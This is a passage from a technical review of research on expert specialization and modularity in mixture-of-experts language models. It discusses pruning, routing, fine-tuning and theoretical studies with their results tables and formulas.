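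With only a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the standard model. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 and the standard model about 15. The table gives the MMLU scores, averaged over subject areas, each with its own set of experts. It also includes a third model, which trained in the standard way and used document pools only in the final phase.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pools in the final phase only | Standard model |
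|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 | about 32 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 | about 27 |

Random guessing would score 25, so with 16 experts the standard model kept almost none of its advantage over guessing, while EMO kept more than 80 percent. The third model used pools for less than 5 percent of its training, yet it lost only 3.5 points with 32 experts. Training can therefore still make groups of experts usable after routes settle early on.

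One sample prompt containing a few worked examples was enough to choose a good set of experts for EMO. Randomly chosen sets soon did no better than guessing as they got smaller, so EMO's experts are not interchangeable.

### What EMO gives up, and what its experts share

Wang and colleagues say the full EMO model matches the standard one, but it scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests.

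| Tests | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The standard model also led on the same four in a shorter run of 130 billion tokens, so the pools probably do lower performance slightly. For someone who would otherwise have to load all 128 experts, losing a point or two may be worthwhile.

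Wang and colleagues grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their router probabilities, to see what the experts in each model have in common. EMO's clusters corresponded to topics such as health, US politics and film reviews, and most tokens from one document fell into the same cluster. The standard model's clusters corresponded to word classes such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were scattered among them. An AI system wrote the cluster descriptions, so the exact labels should be treated with some caution.

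The pools force a document's tokens to share experts, but they don't require two articles about health to use the same ones. A comparison across 24 kinds of web page suggests that related documents share experts. For most pairs of page types, the average router probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The separation was clearest in the later layers.

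The standard model probably also used global balancing. The paper does not state this directly, but it lists micro-batch balancing among the outdated OLMoE features that its two models replaced. If the standard model did use global balancing, which allows experts to specialize by domain, that was not enough to make groups of experts usable alone. Even with a clear domain preference, the router could still send a text's commas and prepositions to experts outside the domain's group, which the document pool prevents.

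EMO's published results cover keeping experts, not removing them. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in an application for children, or restrict access to biomedical experts. They do not report whether removing a group of experts would remove the model's ability in that subject without affecting its other abilities. If several groups can answer medical questions, deleting the most active one might have little effect.

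One result suggests that EMO's groups are limited to their domains. In MMLU's catch-all miscellaneous category, sets of 8 and 32 experts did worse than small models trained from scratch at those sizes, though they matched or beat such models in the named domains. The averages leave out the miscellaneous category.

### Ordinary models that survive with half their experts

Dong and colleagues also ran a keeping test, on DeepSeek-R1 and on DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model with the same architecture that does not write out long chains of reasoning. Their method, EASY-EP, gives expert $i$ a score for a domain by adding up its contributions over sample text:

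$$I_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}\, \|E_i(h_t)\| \,\big(1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde h_t)\big)$$

Here $g_{i,t}$ is the router's weight for the expert on token $t$, and $\|E_i(h_t)\|$ is the size of the expert's output. The last factor is close to zero when the hidden state after the routed experts, $\tilde h_t$, points in almost the same direction as the hidden state before them, $h_t$. Tokens that the experts hardly change therefore get little weight. The sample text for each domain consisted of 25 problems with the model's own answers.

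The table shows average scores on eight tests covering mathematics, code, science, medicine, finance and computer use. The researchers chose a separate set of experts for each domain.

| How they chose the experts | R1, 128 of 256 | R1, 64 of 256 | V3, 128 of 256 | V3, 64 of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASY-EP | 66.6 | 45.2 | 54.1 | 49.2 |
| Total router weight | 56.5 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 37.7 |
| Number of tokens received | 31.6 | 2.6 | 51.4 | 31.7 |
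| At random | 17.4 | 3.3 | 21.8 | 3.5 |

The full R1 and V3 models averaged 67.2 and 54.1. Keeping only the half of the experts that EASY-EP selected preserved 99 percent of R1's average score and all of V3's, but keeping the experts that received the most tokens preserved less than half of R1's. A routing profile can therefore be a poor guide to which experts a domain needs, even when the domain needs only half of them.

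Much of this seemingly strong evidence for domain specialization could instead reflect redundancy. Dong and colleagues also chose a single set of 128 experts for all domains. With that set, R1 scored 61.5 and V3 scored 54.9, slightly above V3's score with all its experts. If the same half of V3's experts can handle every tested domain, the success of separate halves for each domain does not show that the domains depend on different experts. R1, however, scored about 5 points higher with separate sets than with the single set.

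Testing each set on other domains gives a better idea of how specialized it is. In R1, the half of the experts chosen for mathematics scored 79 percent on a mathematics competition, the half for science scored 65 and the half for code scored 38. On code, the mathematics half scored 46, compared with 61 for the code half. The sets are better suited to their own domains but keep a good deal of ability in others, as one would expect if each contains many general experts.

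The sets of experts may be suited to a kind of writing as much as to a subject. When Dong and colleagues chose R1's mathematics experts using ordinary mathematical text of the kind used in pretraining, the competition score fell from 79 to 29. The text was still mathematical, but it no longer resembled the model's own worked solutions. When they used general web text to choose the experts, the score was zero.

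### Why the keeping tests disagree

With only a quarter of its experts left, EMO's standard model broke down, while V3 kept 91 percent of its average score. The method used to choose which experts to keep explains only part of this difference. When Wang and colleagues tried EASY-EP on their standard model, it did better than ranking by router probability when many experts remained, but scores still fell sharply as more experts were removed.

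Size is a more plausible explanation. With only a quarter of its experts, V3 still has well over 100 billion parameters, many times more than EMO's entire standard model. A larger model may also have more experts that can replace one another. However, no one has compared models that differ only in size, and these two also differ in training data and fine-tuning.

The share of experts kept also matters. The main result for DeepSeek-R1 comes from keeping half of its experts, while the main results for EMO come from keeping a quarter and an eighth. With a quarter of its experts, R1 kept only 67 percent of its average score. R1 lost much more than V3, and neither size nor the number of experts can explain the difference, because the two models have the same architecture. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damages the ability to generate long answers, which R1 relies on.

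The average also hides large differences between tasks. With 64 experts per layer, R1's score on the mathematics competition fell only from 77 to 73, but its score on a medical exam fell from 93 to 27. V3's score on the same medical exam fell only from 88 to 85, so R1's drop doesn't show that medical knowledge is spread over more experts than mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the effect of removing experts depends on the task. In two models, REAP, a published method that removes whole experts, preserved the ability to write text and code better than performance on question-answering tests. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 69.0 on 11 tests with 75 percent of its experts, compared with 74.7 for the full model. Keeping the same share of individual neurons, chosen from across the experts, raised the average to as much as 71.9.

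Removing experts sometimes works better than removing neurons, though. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with half of the experts or neurons left, removing experts with REAP gave an average score of 60.8, while two versions of neuron pruning averaged 52.7 and 40.2. The sample text again made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues chose the neurons using five text-generation domains instead of all 11 domains, the score on one programming test rose from 4 to 67 percent with the same number of neurons. A single score for a pruned model is therefore weak evidence about whether its parts are separable unless the sample text and the test are known.

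### Training only the relevant experts

Fine-tuning is a less drastic test than removal, because it can train a few experts without deleting the rest. In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 66 experts per layer, including two shared ones. For each task, they trained only the experts that the router used most, between 2 and 15 per layer on average, and froze everything else. The tasks were mathematics, code, legal judgments, summaries, commands for household devices and translation from Cherokee.

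| What they trained | Average on the tasks | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| All parameters | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LoRA, small additions to the weights | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| Experts with the highest router weights | 50.2 | 60.6 |
| Experts that received the most tokens | 49.4 | 61.5 |

Training a few experts worked almost as well as training the whole model and did less damage to its general abilities. But tokens could still go to any expert, trained or frozen, so the result doesn't show that the chosen experts could do the task alone.

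The result is also weak evidence that the chosen experts were special. Training the same number of random experts instead gave a task average 2.8 points lower in one version and 4.4 points lower in the other, so random experts achieved roughly three quarters or more of the improvement. More than half of the difference came from translation, where random experts scored 13.5 and 20.4 points lower. Cherokee has its own script, so experts that specialize in its characters would be enough to explain this gap, even if no expert specializes in translation.

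In the same study, Wang and colleagues compared the six experts with the highest router scores in each task. Two samples from the same task shared nearly all six, while different tasks shared almost none. This contrasts with the standing committee found in the same model. The fine-tuning tasks differ in language and format, unlike the exam questions in the committee study, so this is further evidence that the kind of text influences routing more than the subject does.

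Wang and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only one model. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) has since used the method as a baseline on four models, including OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b.

### Looking for experts that cause a result

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how strongly the router favours experts rather than removing them. They worked with Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on emotion recognition, MMLU and school mathematics, and looked for two kinds of expert. "Domain experts" are those the router selects often and with high certainty in a domain. "Driver experts" are those for which slightly disturbing the router's scores changes the model's predictions most.

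Multiplying the scores of either domain experts or driver experts by a factor such as 1.2 improved results, while a factor such as 0.8 made them worse. DeepSeekMoE solved 84.6 percent of the mathematics problems normally, 81.3 percent with its domain experts' scores reduced, and 75.8 percent with its driver experts' scores reduced. So an expert's influence on the answer is not the same as how often or how confidently the router selects it.

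Hu and colleagues call this a causal analysis, but their interventions show only that these router scores affect performance, not that the experts are specific to a domain. The measure for domain experts uses data from one domain at a time, so an expert that is heavily used in every domain can score high in all of them. They report the effect of each change only within the target domain and do not compare it with the effect of changing random experts. In the mathematics results, turning up domain experts and turning up driver experts gave identical scores to four decimal places in all three models. Turning them down gave different scores, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake.

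*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) did include controls, but it tested categories of words in a model with only about 80 million parameters. Each layer has 1,024 tiny experts, and each expert reads one direction in the hidden state and writes another. Blocking one expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34 percent, and blocking one for place names lowered theirs by 23 percent. Blocking experts for numbers or for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts for the test prompts.

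Blocking random experts also did nothing, but a random expert out of 1,024 would rarely have been active anyway. Rewriting the output of the expert for place names was a more convincing control. It nearly halved the probability of place names where they were expected and changed nothing on unrelated prompts. Experts this small are more like single neurons than like the experts of a large model, so the result shows that a part can be removed cleanly when it does very little.

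### Whether the router picks the best experts

All these tests start from the router's choices, which may not be the best available. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compares them with alternatives in four models. For each token in a correct solution to a mathematics problem, the researchers drew 32 other sets of experts, each the same size as the router's, from the 32 experts with the highest router scores. They ran each set in one layer, left the rest of the model unchanged, and recorded the probability the model gave the actual next token.

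The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by their average probability under the alternative sets.

| Average under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's set | Best set tried | Router's set was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

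On the hardest tokens, a different set of experts would have raised the probability of the right token by 20 percentage points. The gap was 12 points in gpt-oss-20b, 21 in OLMoE and 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The router's set was the best of the 33 sets less often than the 3 percent expected by chance.

The paper traces the problem to training. In models that rescale the selected experts' weights $g_j$ to sum to 1, the prediction error $C$ changes with an expert's router score $s_j$ as follows, where $h$ is the layer's combined output and $T$ is the set of selected experts:

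$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_h C \cdot \big(E_j(u) - h\big) & \text{if } j \in T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training can compare the experts selected for a token with one another, but it provides no information about what an unselected expert would have done for that token. Load balancing doesn't provide that information either, since it depends only on how tokens are distributed among the experts.

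However, the gap exaggerates the router's failure, because the researchers picked the best set after seeing the right answer. If the alternatives changed the probability at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 would still be about 20 points above the average, and a router would have no way to predict which one it was.

A further experiment suggests that the router could predict some of the better sets of experts. The researchers retrained only the last layer's router, using about 2,000 correct solutions, to favour the sets that had worked better. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then did slightly better on competition mathematics. But in Qwen3, the gap on the hardest tokens rose from 19.2 to 20.5 points, so the retraining did not narrow it.

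The easy tokens matter more for removing experts. On nearly four fifths of the tokens, the sampled sets did almost as well as the router's own, so an expert can be selected very often without being needed. This fits the finding that large models can lose half of their experts with little loss in performance, although pruning affects every token in every layer and small errors can add up. The sampled sets drew only on the top quarter of the layer's experts by router score, so a domain's experts could be interchangeable with one another even if the rest of the layer could not replace them.

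## Whether separate experts and gradient training make a decomposable system

One might reason from the design of a mixture-of-experts model to a conclusion about its functions in four steps:

1. Experts have separate parameters, and the model uses them selectively.
2. Gradient training therefore gives different experts different kinds of input.
3. Those kinds of input match separable functions, such as writing code or recalling medical facts.
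4. Each function depends on a few experts and very little on the rest.

If all of this is true, the trained model is functionally decomposable, and a developer could remove or use its parts with little effect on its other functions. The experts have separate parameters by design, and routing studies leave little doubt that they receive different inputs. The claims about their functions have much weaker support. Nobody knows the correct division of ordinary text, so some of the most informative tests use artificial tasks in which researchers built the division themselves.

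### Separate weights but a shared hidden state

Each expert has its own weights, but all the experts in a layer read from the same residual stream and add their results to it, where later attention layers and experts can read them. Wang and colleagues conclude in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that specialization is a property of these shared hidden states, not of the routing architecture. If so, explaining specialization would be at least as hard as explaining the hidden states.

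Because of this sharing, removing one expert can affect others. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the hidden state $u$ into a part that a layer's router can read and a part that it cannot:

$$u = u_{\text{read}} + u_{\text{unread}}, \qquad W u_{\text{unread}} = 0$$

A linear router with 32 experts can read at most 32 directions of the hidden state, which leaves most of it unread. In six models, classifiers trained on the unread part predicted the next layer's top expert about 65 to 75 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for the part the router had just read. Any expert's output may therefore influence later routing, and removing it could send tokens to different experts in later layers.

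A group of experts isn't a complete model, because it depends on parts that all the experts share, such as the attention layers. The system can still be decomposable in the weaker sense used here, since a developer who keeps only the code experts can also keep all the attention layers. Removing an ability is harder, because deleting the experts for a dangerous subject might leave some of the ability in the shared attention layers.

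### How much separation two modules need

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how much two networks can communicate before their functions mix. They connected two small recurrent networks, called modules, and showed each one a handwritten digit. The pair had to output one of the digits if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognize its own digit and send the other module only a single bit, indicating whether the digit was odd or even.

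The researchers varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. A standard score for structural separation then equals

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

$Q$ runs from 0 for fully connected modules to 0.5 for unconnected ones. Béna and Goodman measured specialization by reading each digit from each module's activity, by switching modules off, and by checking how a module's activity changed when only one digit did. By all three measures, specialization was weak even when $Q$ was above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum.

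An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), gives more exact thresholds. With 100 neurons per module, two of the three measures of specialization began to rise only when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction (1 percent) existed. At a $Q$ of 0.35, or about 18 percent of the connections, a network could show little or no specialization.

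Experts are more like the modules in a different version of the experiment, where both modules saw both digits. Specialization was weaker there and depended mainly on module size, appearing when a single module was too small to recognize both digits. This gives some reason to expect more specialization from many small experts than from a few large ones. Specialization disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, as many features of real text are.

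These experiments show that separate weights aren't enough to separate the modules' functions. But both modules ran on every input, whereas a router can leave an expert out entirely, so the experiments didn't measure how much selective routing adds.

### Why identical experts diverge

All experts start with the same structure and learn by the same method, so it isn't obvious why they would end up with different inputs. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved that this can happen on an artificial yes-or-no task whose examples fall into clusters.

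Suppose an example in cluster A is labeled "yes" if it contains the vector $+v_A$ and "no" if it contains $-v_A$, and cluster B works the same way with $v_B$. Each example contains the signal for its own cluster, a distracting signal from another cluster, a marker that identifies its cluster, and noise. An example with $+v_A$ and $-v_B$ is a "yes" if it belongs to cluster A and a "no" if it belongs to cluster B.

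A single network that scores each of these vectors separately and adds the scores cannot solve this. Let $a$ be the combined score of $+v_A$ and $-v_B$, and $b$ that of $-v_A$ and $+v_B$. To get every case right, the network needs $a > b$ in cluster A and $b > a$ in cluster B. These can't both be true, so it fails at least one of the four cases in which signal and distractor disagree. These cases make up half of all examples, so its error is at least 1/8 when signal and distractor are equally strong.

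A mixture of nonlinear experts can reach nearly perfect accuracy. The router begins by spreading examples almost at random. Each expert's random starting weights suit one cluster slightly better than the others, and training enlarges this advantage. The router then learns to use the cluster markers. Eventually, the experts form groups, each accurate on one cluster, and the router almost always sends an example to the right group.

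In an experiment with four clusters and eight experts, Chen and colleagues also used entropy to measure how mixed each expert's examples were. The entropy is 0 when each expert receives examples from only one cluster and about 1.39 when each receives equal shares from all four.

| Model | Test accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One nonlinear network | 79.5% | not applicable |
| Mixture of linear experts | 93.0% | 1.30 |
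| Mixture of nonlinear experts | 99.5% | 0.10 |

The failure of the linear experts is more instructive because a mixture of linear experts can represent the correct answer exactly, but training didn't reach that solution and the experts remained mixed.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. All signals and markers are orthogonal, each example belongs to one cluster, and the router picks one expert. The proof also requires more experts than clusters, random noise in the routing, and training steps rescaled so that popular experts don't learn faster. The model has a single layer and no attention. A token in a contract doesn't fit the one-cluster assumption, because it is a particular word but also a noun and part of a legal text.

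Clusters also have to be useful for the task. Chen and colleagues found that a mixture did no better than a single network on ordinary photographs. With the largest architecture, the mixture's accuracy was 95.3 percent and the single network's was 95.5 percent. The mixture did help on a task they had designed to contain clusters, telling rotated photographs from upright ones, where it raised accuracy from 88.2 to 92.6 percent.

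In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) extended the result to predicting numerical values, training the experts and router in separate stages. Each cluster has its own function, and all clusters also share another, added with signs that cancel across the data. The experts for each cluster learn both functions. So even when the router sorts inputs correctly, several groups of experts contain the shared function, and removing one group would not remove it.

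### Learned routing compared with the correct division

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether training finds the correct division when the data come from known rules. In the simplest task, the input consists of two numbers and a label $c$ that identifies one of $R$ rules. The answer is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

For the inputs 3 and 4, the first rule gives 10 if $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, and a second rule gives 9 if $\alpha$ is −1 and $\beta$ is 3. Other tasks used more complex rules suited to attention and recurrent networks. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on 2 to 32 rules, with as many modules as rules.

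| Type of network | What determines each module's contribution |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one network |
| Learned routing | Training, using the numbers and the rule label |
| Learned routing from the label | Training, using only the rule label |
| Given routing | The researchers, who assign one module to each rule |

They distinguished collapse, in which some modules go unused, from poor specialization, in which modules serve several rules. If $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the work and $I$ is the mutual information between modules and rules (how much knowing one reveals about the other), two of their measures are

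$$\text{Collapse} = 1 - R \min_m p(m), \qquad \text{Lack of specialization} = 1 - \frac{I(\text{module}; \text{rule})}{\log R}$$

Lower is better for both. With four rules and four modules, they give the following values.

| Arrangement | Collapse | Lack of specialization |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module idle, another serving two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| All modules equally active for every rule | 0 | 1 |

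Networks whose routing was given performed best in most comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Learned routing specialized better than random routing, but it remained far from one module per rule and was prone to collapse. Both problems got worse as the number of rules increased. Letting the router see only the rule label helped slightly. Learned routing usually beat the monolithic network, but often by a small margin, so good performance didn't show that the modules had divided the rules cleanly.

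These networks differed from modern language models in ways that may have made specialization harder. Every module contributed to every answer, as in the blended mixtures that Jacobs and colleagues abandoned. Mittal and colleagues also used no load-balancing loss and did not tune the training settings.

In other respects the task was unusually easy, because the input identified the correct rule and there was exactly one module for each rule. Lasy and colleagues point out that when a layer has as many experts as micro-domains, one would expect an expert for each micro-domain, whether or not experts otherwise combine unrelated features. Real text has no such one-to-one match, so the correct division would be harder to find even if one existed.

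### A near-correct division of real text

*MoE Routing Testbed* comes closest to repeating this test with real text. It uses Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, and a small model that selects four of its 32 experts for each token, so each language could have four experts to itself. A classifier first separated tokens that clearly belonged to one language from digits, punctuation and names that occur in several. The reference router sent the single-language tokens to their language's experts and left the rest to learned routing.

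This arrangement predicted text better than every learned router in the study, and worked best when it fixed the routes of about half the tokens. Sending all tokens to their language's experts was worse than learned routing. These results are evidence against both the idea that training finds the best division by itself and the idea that the best division strictly follows domains. Languages with different scripts are also much easier to tell apart than medicine and law in English.

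A better match between experts and functions appears in robot control. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) describes a model that turns images and instructions into movements. When the researchers forced the model to use one expert in a task where the router had never selected it, the robot made grasping movements, which it did not do with the other experts. This is evidence of what the expert does, not only which inputs it receives. However, the paper's examples are among the clearest cases, and two of the four experts shown worked mainly in one task each.

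### Recognizable parts that cannot work alone

Even if experts match functions, each function might still need the rest of the model. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, separated these questions in image classifiers. They divided a layer into four modules and added a loss that encouraged each image to activate mainly one module and each batch to use all four. In one version all the modules ran during training, and in the other only the most active one did.

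Both versions developed modules associated with particular kinds of image. But when Rossigneux and Haroun ran only the most active module, the version trained with all four modules did much worse, because they had come to rely on one another. The version trained with one module at a time reached 57.8 percent accuracy, close to the 58.8 percent of an ordinary network.

Language models with top-$k$ routing fall between these versions. Training makes the eight experts selected for a token work without the others in their layer, but it doesn't make them work without the experts that neighbouring tokens use. This may be why EMO's standard counterpart did so badly with only a quarter of its experts, even though it uses only a small fraction of them for any one token.

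Rossigneux and Haroun also switched off each module and compared the drop in accuracy on the classes that mainly used it with the drop on other classes. The table gives these drops in percentage points for the second and third hidden layers after the image-processing stage.

| Network | Layer | Loss on its own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with competing modules | 2 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
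| Ordinary, divided into blocks | 2 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Trained with competing modules | 3 | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary, divided into blocks | 3 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In layer 2, blocks of an ordinary network showed almost as large a difference as the trained modules. Assigning each class to the block that responds most strongly to it probably creates some difference by itself. Ablation studies of experts need a similar comparison with arbitrary groups of neurons before their results can be attributed to the boundaries between experts.

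The removal tests on DeepSeek-R1 remain the best evidence that functions in large language models depend on particular experts, but they showed only partial dependence.

### Whether human subjects are the wrong yardstick

Someone who accepts all this evidence could still object that "medicine" and "law" are human categories, and that a model might divide its work in a way we have no word for. The narrow tasks that Herbst and colleagues describe, such as closing brackets, support this objection, as does the poor performance of strict routing by language.

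The objection is a good reason not to conclude that experts have no functions, but it is a weaker defence of decomposability. In the experiments by Mittal and colleagues, the correct division came from the rules that generated the data, not from human labels, and learned routing still did not find it. The keeping tests don't depend on experts having a recognizable subject either. They measure only whether some small set of experts can do a task, and EMO's standard counterpart failed them.

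Such a set might still work for some odd combination of tasks, like closing brackets and completing chemical names. This would interest someone studying the model but would hardly help a developer who wants a small medical model. To test the claim, researchers would also have to name the functions before looking at the routing, because any collection of tokens can count as a "kind of input" if they define the kind afterwards.

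### Groups, paths and neurons

The functional unit might also be a sequence of experts rather than a single one. Ye and colleagues propose the path, meaning the top-ranked experts that a token passes through in successive layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths in Python type annotations, before lists and in times of day. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path through nine middle layers often had related meanings across languages, such as English and Chinese words for exhibitions.

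Paths do seem to carry information that single experts don't. But nine layers of 32 experts allow $32^9$ paths, or about 35 trillion, so paths can divide text very finely. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an entropy of 22.2 bits for the paths that about 7 million tokens took through a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. That is equivalent to about 4.8 million equally common paths. Most complete paths would then occur only once or twice, and a group of tokens that small can easily look coherent.

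Ye and colleagues partly controlled for this by clustering tokens across the same nine layers, using either the part of the hidden state that the router reads or the part it doesn't. At least 95 percent of the clusters were interpretable in both cases, so interpretability alone is weak evidence about routing. But ten sampled tokens included an average of 4.3 different vocabulary items when the clusters came from the part the router reads, and 1.1 when they came from the unread part. This supports the claim that routing follows something more abstract than token identity.

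However, deleting the experts on one path would disrupt many other paths, because each expert in those nine layers belongs to more than a trillion possible paths. Paths may help researchers describe what a model does even if they don't make its functions separable.

Groups of experts are a more practical unit, since a developer can load or delete them. But EMO's small groups work alone only because of special training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 can work with only half of their experts, but half is still too large a group to be a good candidate for a single function.

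If the unit is instead a set of neurons spread over many experts, the model may well be decomposable, but its division into experts would not be the reason, since dense models also have neurons. The original inference depends on the boundaries between experts, so it fails if the functions cross them.

### Whether load balancing hides a better division

Experts might divide their work cleanly if load balancing did not force the router to spread tokens out. This possibility is a strong objection to conclusions drawn from models with micro-batch balancing, which clearly weakens domain preferences. *MoE Routing Testbed* also found that load balancing conflicts with specialization, and balancing over more sequences reduced the conflict.

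Removing load balancing wouldn't necessarily produce a clean division among experts. OLMoE had idle experts when trained without the balancing loss, and the networks that Mittal and colleagues trained without one also collapsed. Even with balancing over the whole batch, no learned router in the testbed matched the reference router. So although micro-batch balancing can prevent specialization, removing it doesn't create pressure towards separable functions.

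### Structure that comes from an added constraint

EMO produced groups of experts that work without the rest, and Wang and colleagues describe its modularity as "emergent". But its standard counterpart, which had the same architecture and was trained without document pools, did not end up with usable groups. The architecture therefore allowed such groups to form but was not enough to produce them.

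The constraint did not specify the subjects of EMO's groups, such as health and US politics, so these emerged from the data. A group's ability to process a whole document, however, was much closer to a direct result of the constraint.

Other networks show the same dependence on training. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks had to remember two independent streams of information. Their neurons kept responding to mixtures of both unless training included a term that made two groups of neurons respond differently.

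Some training constraints may do little to make a model decomposable. ModuleFormer, an earlier language model, used a loss that rewarded a close statistical link between tokens and experts. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, it performed no better than a standard model and deteriorated badly with fewer than 40 percent of its experts. Rossigneux and Haroun succeeded with a similar reward in image classifiers, perhaps because one module had to handle a whole image. A language model can link each token closely to an expert and still send the tokens of one sentence to experts across the whole layer. EMO prevents this by restricting the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts.

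Load balancing is also an added constraint, so arguably no large mixture-of-experts model is free of them. But constraints differ in how directly they encourage experts to divide by domain. Global balancing allows domain preferences without rewarding them, EMO's pools reward sharing experts within a document, and the loss that Li and colleagues added rewards separation between labelled domains. The more directly a constraint rewards a division, the less we can infer from that division about what separate experts and gradient descent would produce by themselves.
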